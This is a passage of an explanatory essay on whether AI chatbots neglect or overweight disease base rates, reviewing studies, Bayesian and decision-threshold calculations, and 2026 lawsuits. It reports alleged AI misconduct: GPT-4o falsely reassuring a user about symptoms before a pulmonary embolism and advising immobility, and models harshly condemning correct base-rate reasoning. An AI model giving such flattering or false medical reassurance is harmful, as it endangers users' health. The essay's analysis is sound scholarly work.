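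The result most relevant to medicine came when Li and Rui tried to correct the answers with four prompts, each more explicit than the last. The fourth told GPT-4o to estimate the base rate and the two likelihoods, then combine them with Bayes' rule. The model did so, but its estimates of the base rate for Adam's field now ranged from 10% to 30%, compared with 2% to 4% when they asked for the base rate alone. The final answers fell only to between 26% and 42%.

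A model that starts from a base rate of 20% when the true rate is 2% ends up with odds 12 times too high, even if it makes no other mistake. Morgan and colleagues found that primary care practitioners also start from base rates that are too high. The Jason test can't reveal this error because its prompt states the base rate, whereas a symptom question doesn't.

### Newer tests

Later studies differ on how general the problem is. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that models, including GPT-4, gave more weight to personality traits than to base rates, even when the prompt stated the base rate. The models also often gave different answers to the same question, so a single answer would show little about how a model uses base rates.

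Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave 12 models a set of classic psychology questions, ten of which were about beliefs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while a smaller model of the same generation got five right and an older one got two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the models that failed with Jason, also gave mostly rational answers.

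The two results are easier to reconcile than they appear, because the item that Bini and colleagues label base-rate neglect can be answered without a base rate. It is the Linda question, which asks whether a politically active woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The question does test whether a model judges by resemblance, but it is so famous that models have probably seen the solution many times, whereas Li and Rui wrote new descriptions for their test.

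Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on a much larger set of questions. They gave each model every question with and without something that tends to bias people, such as an irrelevant number. For questions about judgment, this moved the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. That score pools 30 biases, including loss aversion and the reluctance to abandon a failing project, so it doesn't show how much the models neglected base rates. An appendix mentions a model that puts the chance of a disease at 90% when the correct figure is 10%, but this is an illustration of base-rate neglect, not a result.

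The study is more useful for showing what doesn't help. Debiasing instructions lowered accuracy on the judgment questions by 4.4%, although they made the models much less likely to pick whichever option came first. Telling a model to avoid bias evidently doesn't have the same effect as telling it to compute something. Huang and colleagues also altered the numbers that Llama and Qwen produce internally as they process a question, which cut the share of biased judgments by about 28%. But Qwen's scores on general benchmarks fell by 19 percentage points, and altering the numbers in random directions reduced bias nearly as much. The method may therefore have disrupted the models' answers more than it improved their reasoning.

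All of these models were well behind the best ones by the time the studies appeared. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, published in September 2026, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o whether a man or woman who performs surgery is likely to be a doctor. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may have the same effect as the word "compute". Huang and colleagues leave such models to future work. The evidence for neglect is therefore strongest for older models, which the fewest people still use.

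### What people write about

If models do judge by resemblance, or start from the wrong base rates, one possible cause is the text they learn from. Someone whose headache goes away after two days has nothing to write about. Someone whose headache turns out to be a brain tumour may write about it for years, and their doctors may publish the case. Texts about headaches therefore overstate how often tumours cause them:

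odds of a tumour in the text = odds among people × (text per tumour headache / text per harmless headache)

Based on the earlier figures, someone with a recent headache has at most about a 5 in 10,000 chance of having a tumour. If a headache from a tumour led to 1,000 times as much writing as a harmless one (an invented number), about a third of what people write about their headaches would concern tumours. A model that reproduced this text perfectly would greatly overstate the chance that a headache comes from a tumour.

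Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter build a general theory on this idea in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024). They argue that models learn the statistics of their training text very well but can't check how that text came to be written. In their example, people on programming forums who don't know the answer to a question don't post, so the training text contains thousands of confident answers and hardly any admissions of ignorance. Harmless symptoms go unrecorded in much the same way.

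The theory also covers the user's wording. A prompt narrows down which training text is relevant, and this can distort the base rate even if the text as a whole is balanced. Someone who asks whether a headache could be a brain tumour directs the model to text about people who had both. This is plausible, but Scholten and colleagues offer a framework with hypothetical examples and did not test it experimentally. Training text also contains plain statements that most headaches are harmless. One such statement could teach a model more about base rates than a hundred case reports, so counting mentions can't show what a model has learned.

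In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared training text with health statistics. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear near words for demographic groups in the Pile, a large public collection of English text for training models. White people were the racial or ethnic group that appeared most often for 87 of the diseases. In the American statistics, available for 15 diseases, Indigenous people often had the highest rate.

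They then measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences linking a disease to a group, and ranked the groups by that probability. For models trained only on the Pile, these rankings had almost no correlation with the real ones. Other models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, did no better. Their median correlation was −0.05 and the highest was 0.33, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

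The comparison is flawed because one of the test sentences stated that patients with a given disease are usually from a given group, while the health statistics gave only the rate of disease within each group. A group's share of patients also depends on its size. White Americans can make up most of the patients with a disease that is more common among Indigenous Americans, so a model's answer could have conflicted with the statistics and still been right about the sentence. The study also concerns which groups have a disease, not how common the disease is overall. A model could fail this test and still correctly rate migraine as far more common than brain cancer.

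Word counts do contain a good deal of diagnostic information. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, took 719 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each with five possible diagnoses. GPT-4o picked out five findings from each case, such as double vision or a drooping eyelid. A simple program then searched a model's training text, counted how often each disease appeared there and how often it appeared near each finding, and scored the diagnoses. Leaving out a small technical correction, the score is

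score of disease d = log C(d) + sum over findings x of log [C(d, x) / C(d)]

Here C(d) is the number of times the text names the disease, and C(d, x) is the number of times it names the disease near the finding. The formula applies Bayes' rule but treats the findings as independent of one another for any given disease, and it replaces the base rate with how often people write about the disease.

The program answered 46.7% of the questions correctly using the training text of OLMo 7B, a small open model that scored 44.1%. With a reconstruction of the training text for Meta's LLaMA 65B, the program scored 44.5% and the model 47.0%. Guessing would score 20%. A method with no information about prevalence can therefore match a language model on exam questions, so a good exam score doesn't prove that a model has learned how common diseases are.

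The program and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, compared with the 20.6% expected by chance. The overlap would have been much larger if OLMo had been doing the same thing as the program, so it would be wrong to conclude that these models simply count words. Jia and colleagues also point out that neither model was close to the best available.

Training text that misrepresents how common diseases are can lead a model to overestimate or underestimate a rare disease. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a test on 49 diseases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was much less accurate on the rarest third. It attributes this to medical text mentioning common diseases more often, which leads the model to give them too much probability and rare ones too little. A model that judged only by how closely symptoms resemble a disease would have no reason to do worse on rare diseases, unless it also knew less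 about their symptoms. Training text could plausibly make a model overestimate the probability of brain tumours, which are rare but much discussed, and underestimate rare diseases that hardly anyone writes about. If so, it is too coarse to ask whether models overestimate rare diseases in general.

### Training on pairs of answers

Li and Rui propose another cause, which they call a conjecture. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred one comes out ahead. For a prompt x, the training minimises

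loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The conjecture is that this formula trains models to neglect base rates. It compares one good answer with one bad answer at a time, so the result doesn't depend on how common each kind is, and it rewards attention to whatever features distinguish them. A model trained this way would become very sensitive to typical features. It would learn Bayes' rule separately, from worked mathematics problems in its training data, and would use it only on questions that resembled them.

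This argument would explain the results, but it conflates two base rates. The formula leaves out how common good answers are among all answers. That doesn't mean the trained model will ignore how common brain tumours are among people with headaches. Suppose one answer says that a tumour is very unlikely and another says that it is a serious possibility. If raters prefer the first answer in nine comparisons out of ten, the loss is lowest when its score is higher by log 9, or about 2.2, so training rewards the answer with the more accurate base rate. Training would reward the alarming answer if raters preferred it, but the fault would then lie with their preferences rather than the formula.

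Testing the conjecture would require giving the Jason question to the same model before and after preference training. Li and Rui used only models that had already been through it. The closest comparison is in *Cross-Care*, where Chen and colleagues examined several versions of Llama 2. Training directly on pairs of answers barely changed how the model ranked racial groups, but the ranking changed noticeably in the chat version, which was trained on human feedback through a reward model. No version matched real prevalence better than the original, which already matched it poorly, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the training text matters more. This counts slightly against the conjecture, though linking diseases to groups is a different task from using a base rate. A simpler explanation is that people neglect base rates and models learn from what people write.

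### From professors to patients

The biggest weakness in the case is that its clearest experiments are about professors and graduate students. Medicine differs in ways that could make models either better or worse at using base rates. Medical texts often mention that a disease is rare, and a description of symptoms may prompt a model to use that information. But exam questions and case reports are full of patients who match the textbook picture of an unusual disease. The probabilities in medicine are also far more extreme, and confusing 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 10 is a different error from confusing 25% with 75%.

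*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) does test newer models on medical cases. It gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout four diagnostic tasks, including ones on diabetes and structural heart disease, and let them diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. But it examines whether a model's decisions fit the probabilities it states, and they can fit even if the model starts from the wrong base rate.

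A direct test would keep the symptoms fixed and change only the prevalence. Nobody seems to have published such a test for language models, though one may exist in the medical literature. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a related method for people, which compares their decisions about a disease with a low base rate and one with a high base rate. Participants don't have to calculate anything or know the true prevalence. But the evidence may be stronger for one disease than the other, so it would be cleaner to use one disease at two levels of prevalence.

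Influenza would suit a test of whether models use base rates. Two prompts could describe Cai and colleagues' patient, who has a cough and chills but no fever, and state that either 10% or 30% of people with flu-like illness in the area have influenza. The model's odds of influenza should be about 3.9 times as high for the second prompt, since (30/70) / (10/90) ≈ 3.9. A model that judged only by resemblance would give about the same odds for both. Another pair of prompts could replace the percentages with the month, January or July. The model would then have to supply the base rate itself, as it does when a real person asks.

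## The case that models know base rates and sometimes lean on them too much

A model that has learned base rates should be able to supply them when a question describes a patient without mentioning prevalence. Morgan and colleagues' four primary care cases test this ability, and models have mostly done better on them than doctors did. The opposite view to the last section's starts from this result and holds that a model's typical mistake is to stay with a common disease when the findings point to a rare one.

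### GPT-4 and the primary care patients

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the four patients and the Casscells question. They ran each case 100 times, with a prompt that made the model give specific numbers.

| Median estimate (Rodman and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Practitioners | Evidence |
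|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the X-ray | 72% | 80% | 25–42% |
| Breast cancer, before the mammogram | 1% | 5% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, before the stress test | 3% | 10% | 1–4% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, after a positive stress test | 69% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection, before the urine culture | 26% | 20% | 0–1% |
| Casscells question, after a positive result | 2% | 95% | 2% |

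GPT-4 got the Casscells question right almost every time. Its pre-test estimates for three of the four patients were also closer to the evidence than the practitioners' were.

GPT-4's success with breast cancer was partly luck. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) later reported its estimates more precisely, as 1.4% before the mammogram and 7.8% after a positive one. The first estimate was about five times too high. The increase to 7.8% was too small, because it multiplies the odds by only 6, while the published likelihood ratio for a positive mammogram is 13 to 33. The two errors cancelled out, which put the final estimate within the evidence range of 3–9%.

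For the heart patient, GPT-4 gave a correct starting probability of 2.5%, then raised it to 68.7% after a positive stress test, which multiplied the odds by about 86. The evidence supports a factor of 2 to 2.7, and even the practitioners' estimates implied a factor of only 21. A model can evidently start from the correct base rate and still end up with an estimate as wrong as that of a doctor who didn't know it.

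GPT-4 was asked for the chance that the man with arthritis had a urinary tract infection, although the only signs of one were the smell of his urine and a trace of blood in it. The model seems to have accepted that framing. It estimated a 90% chance of infection after a positive culture, when the true figure is at most about 8%. Rodman and colleagues note that some practitioners recognised the problem with the wording. Someone who asks a chatbot whether smelly urine means an infection frames the question in much the same way.

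Even for this man, GPT-4's answers were off by 26 percentage points on average and the practitioners' by 32, although GPT-4's median was further from the truth. GPT-4's answers were close together, while many practitioners gave very high ones. This consistency has a drawback for a worried user, because asking GPT-4 again will usually produce the same mistake, while a second doctor may well give a different estimate.

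### Later models

Brodeur and colleagues gave the same cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. Its median estimate for breast cancer before the mammogram was 0.3%, which is within the evidence range. For the heart patient, its estimate rose from 5% to 10.9% after a positive stress test. That multiplies the odds by 2.3, which matches the evidence.

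o1-preview's other estimates improved less. It gave the man with arthritis a 15% chance of a urinary infection before the culture and 90% after a positive one. Its initial estimate for pneumonia was 70%, hardly better than GPT-4's 72%. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, describes o1-preview as only modestly better than GPT-4 on these cases overall.

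The pneumonia patient matched the textbook picture of the disease, while the woman at her annual visit had no symptoms. Perhaps models have good base rates for groups that researchers often study, such as women who attend screening, and judge by resemblance when a patient looks typical. Four patients are too few to establish this.

Nobody seems to have published results on the same cases for a model from 2026, but Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a related task. The revised Geneva score estimates the risk of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, before any scan. A patient who is over 65 (1 point), has a heart rate of at least 95 (5 points), has pain in one leg (3 points) and is coughing up blood (2 points) has 11 points, the minimum for the high-risk group. In all 20 attempts, the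 model gave every finding the published number of points, although the prompts never named the score.

Heston and Hwang then described all 384 possible combinations of findings and asked the model whether the risk was low, intermediate or high. When they stated whether each finding was present or absent, the model agreed with the score on only 41.7% of the combinations. In nearly all of the disagreements, the model rated the risk too low, and it rated 24.2% of the high-risk patients as low risk. When they listed only the findings that were present and stated that all others were absent, agreement rose to 62.6%, and the model rated only 1.4% of the high-risk patients as low risk.

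Relying too much on a low base rate could make risk estimates too low, but it wouldn't explain this difference. Both prompts gave the same information about the same patients, so the base rate was the same. Heston and Hwang suspect that the model wrongly treated each absent finding on the list as further evidence of low risk. The model also sometimes lowered the risk when a patient had an additional risk factor. The study gave every combination equal weight, including ones that hardly any patient has, so 41.7% doesn't estimate how often the model would agree with the score in a clinic. The study mainly shows that a model can reproduce risk figures perfectly and still misapply them.

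### When a common disease outranks the right one

The most direct evidence that models rely too much on prevalence comes from *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors*, which introduces a test called DiagRare. The test has 696 written cases covering 58 diseases, and the present and absent findings in each case are supposed to logically determine the diagnosis. The five leading models in the study ranked the correct disease first in 31.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

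The weakest model made 476 errors, and in 278 of them it gave the same common disease, for patients who had 45 unrelated ones. The study measures how varied the model's answers were by their entropy,

entropy = −(sum over diseases of p × log₂ p)

where p is the share of answers that name a given disease. Answers spread evenly over 58 diseases have an entropy of log₂ 58, or about 5.86 bits. The weakest model's had 3.33 bits, which is what answers spread evenly over only about 10 diseases would have.

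For rare diseases, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, included the correct diagnosis in its top three 99.7% of the time but ranked it first only 86.3% of the time. The study concludes that prevalence distorted the ranking, which would fit the *MoBayes* finding that GPT-5.4 was less accurate on rare diseases.

To see whether a model relies too much on prevalence, it helps to let the weights in Bayes' rule vary:

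odds after the findings = (odds before)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ

Correct reasoning has a = 1 and b = 1. Base-rate neglect means a is below 1. In Li and Rui's test with Jason and the typical computer scientist, GPT-4o's answers imply that a was about 0.1. Too much reliance on base rates means a is above 1.

Suppose one disease is 100 times as common as another, but the findings are 1,000 times as likely in the rare one. The rare disease is then 10 times as likely and should come first. If a model doubles the weight of prevalence (a = 2), the common disease ranks first, by 10,000 to 1,000. It also ranks first if the model weighs prevalence correctly but halves the weight of the findings (b = 0.5), by 100 to about 32. The ranking depends only on the ratio of a to b, so we can't tell from it whether the model overrated prevalence or underrated the findings.

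At least some errors in DiagRare are more likely to come from underrating the evidence. If a finding rules out the common disease, the odds of that disease fall to zero, however common it was. A model that still ranks it first can't have treated the finding as decisive. That is a mistake on a logic test, but it may be sensible with real patients, who forget symptoms and whose tests can be wrong. Claude's accuracy also rose from 84.5% to 97.0% as the cases stated more absent findings, but fell as they stated more positive ones. Absent findings helped here, unlike in the Geneva test, probably because they can eliminate a competing disease in DiagRare.

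DiagRare averages 12 cases per disease, whereas a clinic may see one disease thousands of times as often as another. When the findings leave any doubt, a habit of choosing the common disease will therefore cause more errors on this test than in a clinic. One of the five models made no errors, so the problem is not inherent in language models.

### Turning a majority into a certainty

Models might also exaggerate modest differences in prevalence. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases that didn't mention the patient's sex and asked four models to label each patient male or female. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model all answered "female" every time for psychiatry and "male" every time for cardiology. Depression and anxiety disorders are only 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as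 in men, so about 60% to 67% of these patients should be women.

The models could have produced this result without being certain of the patient's sex. If a model correctly assigns a 60% to 67% probability to the patient being a woman, and must answer in one word, its best strategy is to always answer "female", which will be right 60% to 67% of the time. If it varied its answers to match the true proportions, it would be right only 52% to 56% of the time.

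However, the models sampled their answers at random from internal probabilities rather than always giving the most likely one. The researchers controlled the randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of T, the model raises each probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the temperature of 0.5 used for the psychiatry result squares the odds. Odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, and a model whose internal probabilities matched the true ratio would still have said "male" about a fifth of the time. The internal probabilities must therefore have been more extreme than the real ones, although training may just have taught the models to choose the likelier option.

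When the prompt allowed the models to abstain, at the same temperature, GPT-4o-mini did so in every case, Claude in 84%, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%, which suggests they had no firm belief about the patient's sex. Tsintsiper and colleagues attribute the labels to stereotypes in medical writing rather than to learned prevalence. Asking for a percentage would have better tested whether the models exaggerate.

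In a further experiment, closer to a symptom question, the researchers stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. In 58% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the model, the lists for the man and the woman differed by at least one disease. The researchers had written the cases so that the initial investigation should be the same for both sexes. Some of the differences may be correct, because some diseases are more common in one sex, and some may be chance variation between runs. The lists also became less similar at higher temperatures.

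### Base rates that models call unfair

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* reports that models use a base rate and then express disapproval of someone else who does. The psychologists Nykko Vitali and Mahzarin Banaji told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. GPT-4o's median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 73%, and Claude's was about 67%. The researchers then told the models that one of the two had performed surgery, and the models' new estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own numbers.

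That is weaker evidence of skill with base rates than it seems. In at least 99% of the runs, the models' output put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor whatever the base rate, and a model that ignored base rates would get the same answer.

In another experiment, the models answered similar questions about a pilot and a flight attendant. The models then read about a person who thought that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same, and rated that person's fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 for each trait, and Claude's was 1. Human participants' medians were 3 to 4.

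Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used the same kind of reasoning. But if no nurse ever performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certain to be doctors, so the person the models criticised was wrong. A pilot study provided a fairer test by including construction workers pouring concrete. Other people pour concrete too, so base rates still matter, and both models rated the person just as harshly. Human participants did not significantly condemn the person in this example.

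A model may therefore have learned a base rate but tend not to state it when it concerns a group such as women. If this carries over to medicine, it could affect answers about diseases that are more common in one sex or ethnic group. This tendency is unlikely to stop a chatbot from saying that most headaches are harmless.

### Settling on one answer early

People often cite another study, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), as proof that models commit to a diagnosis too soon. The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors. They revealed each case in stages, asking first for the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) and later for the final one. All the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time,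 according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. Yet every model failed on more than 80% of the lists of possible diagnoses.

The scoring explains much of that figure. A model passed only if its answer included every correct option and no incorrect one. With partial credit, its accuracy on these lists was about 75%, according to an analysis by Peter Attia MD. The two numbers are compatible. If a question has six options (an invented number) and a model judges each correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole list right is

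0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18

The model fails 82% of the time. The study did not show that models usually miss the patient's disease, though a reader who hears that they fail on more than 80% of early diagnoses may assume this.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", while doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model fails whether it adds an extra disease or leaves one out. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a test based on emergency department records, models without special training listed too many diagnoses rather than too few. They listed between 1.76 and 6 per visit, when the records contained about 1.4. A human clinician listed 2.6. The study attributes the extra diagnoses to the records, which leave out much of the information a doctor would use to rule diseases out.

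In the journal version of the study by Brodeur and colleagues, which used the records of 76 real emergency patients, models also did well early in a patient's care. When patients had just arrived, OpenAI's o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two experienced doctors. The gap was smaller by the time patients were admitted to the hospital.

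These results conflict less than they appear to, because here an answer scored well if the correct disease was anywhere on a list of up to five, whereas Rao's team required the whole list to be right. The physician allenlimd argues in a commentary, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that scoring that rewards long lists favours models most when there is little information to narrow the list.

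Rao's team also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably made some models look worse than they are in ordinary use. But the cases are public, and a family doctor points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) that models may have seen them in training, which would make the scores too high.

Even if models settle early, this would show too much reliance on base rates only if they tended to settle on common diseases. They could also settle on a rare disease that the symptoms resemble, and the failure rates don't distinguish between the two cases.

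### Ranking diseases and estimating risk

A model can give prevalence too much weight when it ranks diseases and too little when it estimates someone's risk, because the two tasks use different base rates. Ranking diseases only requires comparing P(D) × P(S|D), the base rate of each disease times the chance of the symptom in people who have it. Estimating the probability of a disease also requires dividing that product by P(S), the share of all people who have the symptom, including those with no disease. Counting people with no disease doesn't change the ranking, but for an everyday complaint it greatly lowers the probability of each disease.

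Suppose that 10,000 people ask about tiredness, and that 9,700 of them have no disease that explains it, 240 have disease A, 50 have disease B and 10 have disease C. Suppose also that tiredness is equally common in all three diseases, so that these numbers reflect only how common each disease is. The table compares the correct probabilities with the estimates of two models. Both models leave out the 9,700 people with no such disease, and one also gives prevalence double weight (a = 2) when it compares the diseases.

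| Cause of the tiredness | People | Correct probability | Model that leaves out people without a disease | Model that also doubles the weight of prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 240 | 2.4% | 80% | 95.7% |
| Disease B | 50 | 0.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| Disease C | 10 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.17% |
| No disease | 9,700 | 97% | 0% | 0% |

The model in the last column relies too heavily on prevalence when it compares diseases. It rates A as 576 times as likely as C, when A is only 24 times as likely, so a person who has C might never hear of it. It also overstates the risk of every disease on the list. Its estimate for A is 40 times too high because it neglects the most important base rate in the example, the 97% of people who have no disease.

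DiagRare can't detect this second error because all its patients are ill. However, a model does lose points on DiagRare if it favors common diseases too strongly.

The table is an illustration, and the studies so far don't show that any one model makes both errors. They do show that ranking tests can't settle whether a model overstates risk, and that correcting one error can worsen the other. Telling the model in the last column to consider rare diseases might correct C relative to A, but it would also raise the estimate for C from 0.17% to 3.3%, when the correct figure is 0.1%. Telling it that common diseases are common would push C even lower and leave A near 100%. To bring A down to 2.4%, the model has to count the people who are tired but not ill.

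## The case for warning about unlikely but serious disease

A tired person who learns they have a 2.4% chance of a particular disease still has to decide whether to see a doctor. People who hold the third view of chatbots and base rates accept that most of the serious diseases a chatbot mentions are unlikely, but they think it should often warn about them anyway, because ignoring a serious disease usually does far more harm than an unnecessary visit.

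### The action threshold

Meehl and Rosen's rule requires more than half of all positive results to be correct, and it treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. Pauker and Kassirer dropped that assumption in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation, which starts by giving each of four outcomes a utility, a number for how good it is.

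| | The person is ill | The person is well |
|---|---|---|
| Acts (for example, sees a doctor) | U₁ | U₂ |
| Does not act | U₃ | U₄ |

If p is the probability of disease, the average utility of acting is p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂, and the average utility of not acting is p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄. Acting is better when

p × (U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p) × (U₄ − U₂)

The difference U₁ − U₃ is the benefit of acting on a sick person, B. The difference U₄ − U₂ is the harm of acting on a well person, H. Substituting them and solving for p gives

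p > H / (H + B)

The right side is the action threshold. It is 50% when B equals H, which is Meehl and Rosen's rule, and 1% when B is 99 times H. In the second case, someone with a 2% chance of disease should act, even though 98 of every 100 such people are well.

B measures how much difference the action makes, not how serious the disease is. If a disease takes the same course whatever doctors do, B is close to zero. When the question is how soon to see a doctor, B is the difference in outcome between going tonight and going next week. That difference may be very large for a blood clot in the lungs and small for a slow-growing tumour, so a chatbot could be right to send one person to hospital over a 1% risk of a clot and tell another with a 5% risk of such a tumour to book a routine appointment.

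The threshold also depends on what the person cares about. For a treatment, Djulbegovic and colleagues write it as

threshold = V × (harm of treatment) / (share of disease harm prevented × harm of untreated disease)

where V is how much the patient minds the treatment's harm compared with the disease's. Suppose a drug seriously harms 1% of the people who take it, the untreated disease seriously harms 20% of those who have it, and the drug prevents half of that. The threshold is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.20), or 10%, for a patient who minds both harms equally. It is 20% for a patient who minds the drug's harm twice as much. At a 15% chance of disease, one should take the drug and the other should not.

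Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that doctors' real thresholds often differ greatly from the calculated ones, partly because people don't maximise average utility when they expect to regret a mistake. The formula is a standard for judging decisions, but it doesn't describe well how people make them.

One visit to a doctor can check for several diseases at once. If nobody has more than one of them, the visit is worthwhile when

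sum over diseases of (pᵢ × Bᵢ) > (1 − sum of pᵢ) × H

Ten diseases that each have a 0.2% chance and a benefit of 99 times H fall well short of the 1% threshold individually, but their combined 2% chance exceeds it. An evaluator who checked the advice one disease at a time would wrongly call it too cautious.

### What urgent advice reveals about probability

Urgent advice alone doesn't prove base-rate neglect. A chatbot that tells someone with a headache to see a doctor may have correctly estimated the chance of a tumour at 1 in 1,000, but treated a missed tumour as at least 999 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

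This defence could excuse any advice unless we ask how much an early visit must help the sick to justify the unnecessary visits. Even a rough estimate can separate cautious advice from indefensible advice. Suppose a visit takes half a day of a healthy person's time. Sending people to a doctor at a risk of 1 in 1,000 makes sense if going now saves someone with the disease at least 999 half-days, or about 1.4 years of life. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would have to save almost 14 years. This estimate overstates the harm of a visit by counting half a day in a waiting room as half a day of lost life, but it also leaves out the doctor's time.

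However, the seriousness of a disease doesn't justify overstating its probability. Suppose a user's true risk is 0.1% and their threshold for seeing a doctor is 1%, so they should stay at home. A chatbot that says 5% to be on the safe side will send them to the doctor. This counts the disease's seriousness twice, because the user's threshold already allows for it. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related double count in treatment decisions, where a new blood clot both defines the disease and serves as its harm. A chatbot can avoid the problem by giving the risk as 1 in 1,000 and explaining separately why a visit is or isn't worthwhile.

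### Reasons for a low threshold

In some emergencies a delay of hours can kill, which makes B very large. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, under-triaged up to 52% of written emergency cases. Making a model less alarmist could make under-triage more common.

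People with rare diseases can go undiagnosed for longer because each doctor they see may reasonably assume a common cause, as many presumably do with the brain tumour patients who need three or more visits before a diagnosis. But if the common cause usually clears up, the rare disease becomes more likely the longer the symptom lasts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people with some symptom has a rare disease that never clears up by itself, and the other 999 have a common complaint that clears up within a month 95% of the time. After a month, about 50 people with the common complaint still have the symptom, along with the one who has the rare disease, so the chance of the rare disease has risen from 0.1% to about 2%.

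A chatbot could therefore tell someone with a new symptom that the disease is very unlikely but that they should see a doctor if the symptom lasts a month. Doctors call this safety-netting. In this example, it sends 51 people to the doctor instead of 1,000, and the one with the disease is among them. This advice doesn't help with a disease that can kill within the month.

A chatbot also can't examine anyone. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people with a symptom are seriously ill, and a physical examination would pick out 100 people, 9 of whom are ill. If a scan is worthwhile above a 5% risk, a doctor can scan those 100, whose risk is 9%. The chatbot can't tell the 1,000 people apart, so it has to treat each as having a 1% risk and can only recommend a scan for everyone or for nobody. This is a good reason to recommend an examination, which does less harm than a scan and so is worthwhile at a lower risk.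 Being unable to examine people doesn't justify estimating their risk above 1%, though, because missing information doesn't make people sicker on average.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Companies also have reason to prefer warnings because people who believe a chatbot falsely reassured them can sue. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. His lawyers' complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), alleges that GPT-4o told him his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure would not count as serious until he had had another 8 to 10 episodes, and that it advised him to stay in his recliner and move as little as possible.

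A couple of weeks later, in July 2025, Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism. His doctors allegedly thought his immobility had probably caused it. The complaint alleges that he had asked GPT-4o about tenderness in his groin hours earlier, and that it linked the tenderness to his long-standing gut and pelvic problems and called it "not something dangerous". OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

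If these allegations are accurate, the model misjudged the base rate as well as the costs of error. The right reference class for Winters was people who had hardly moved for weeks, who get blood clots more often than other people with a sensitive gut. The correct base rate alone would have justified a warning. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had also diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. A confident diagnosis can make a new symptom seem less alarming by appearing to explain it.

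The complaint also describes a change over time. In October 2024, when Winters asked about numbness in his thigh, GPT-4o allegedly listed possible causes, explained when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. Such advice allegedly became rarer as his conversations grew longer. A test of single questions would miss this change.

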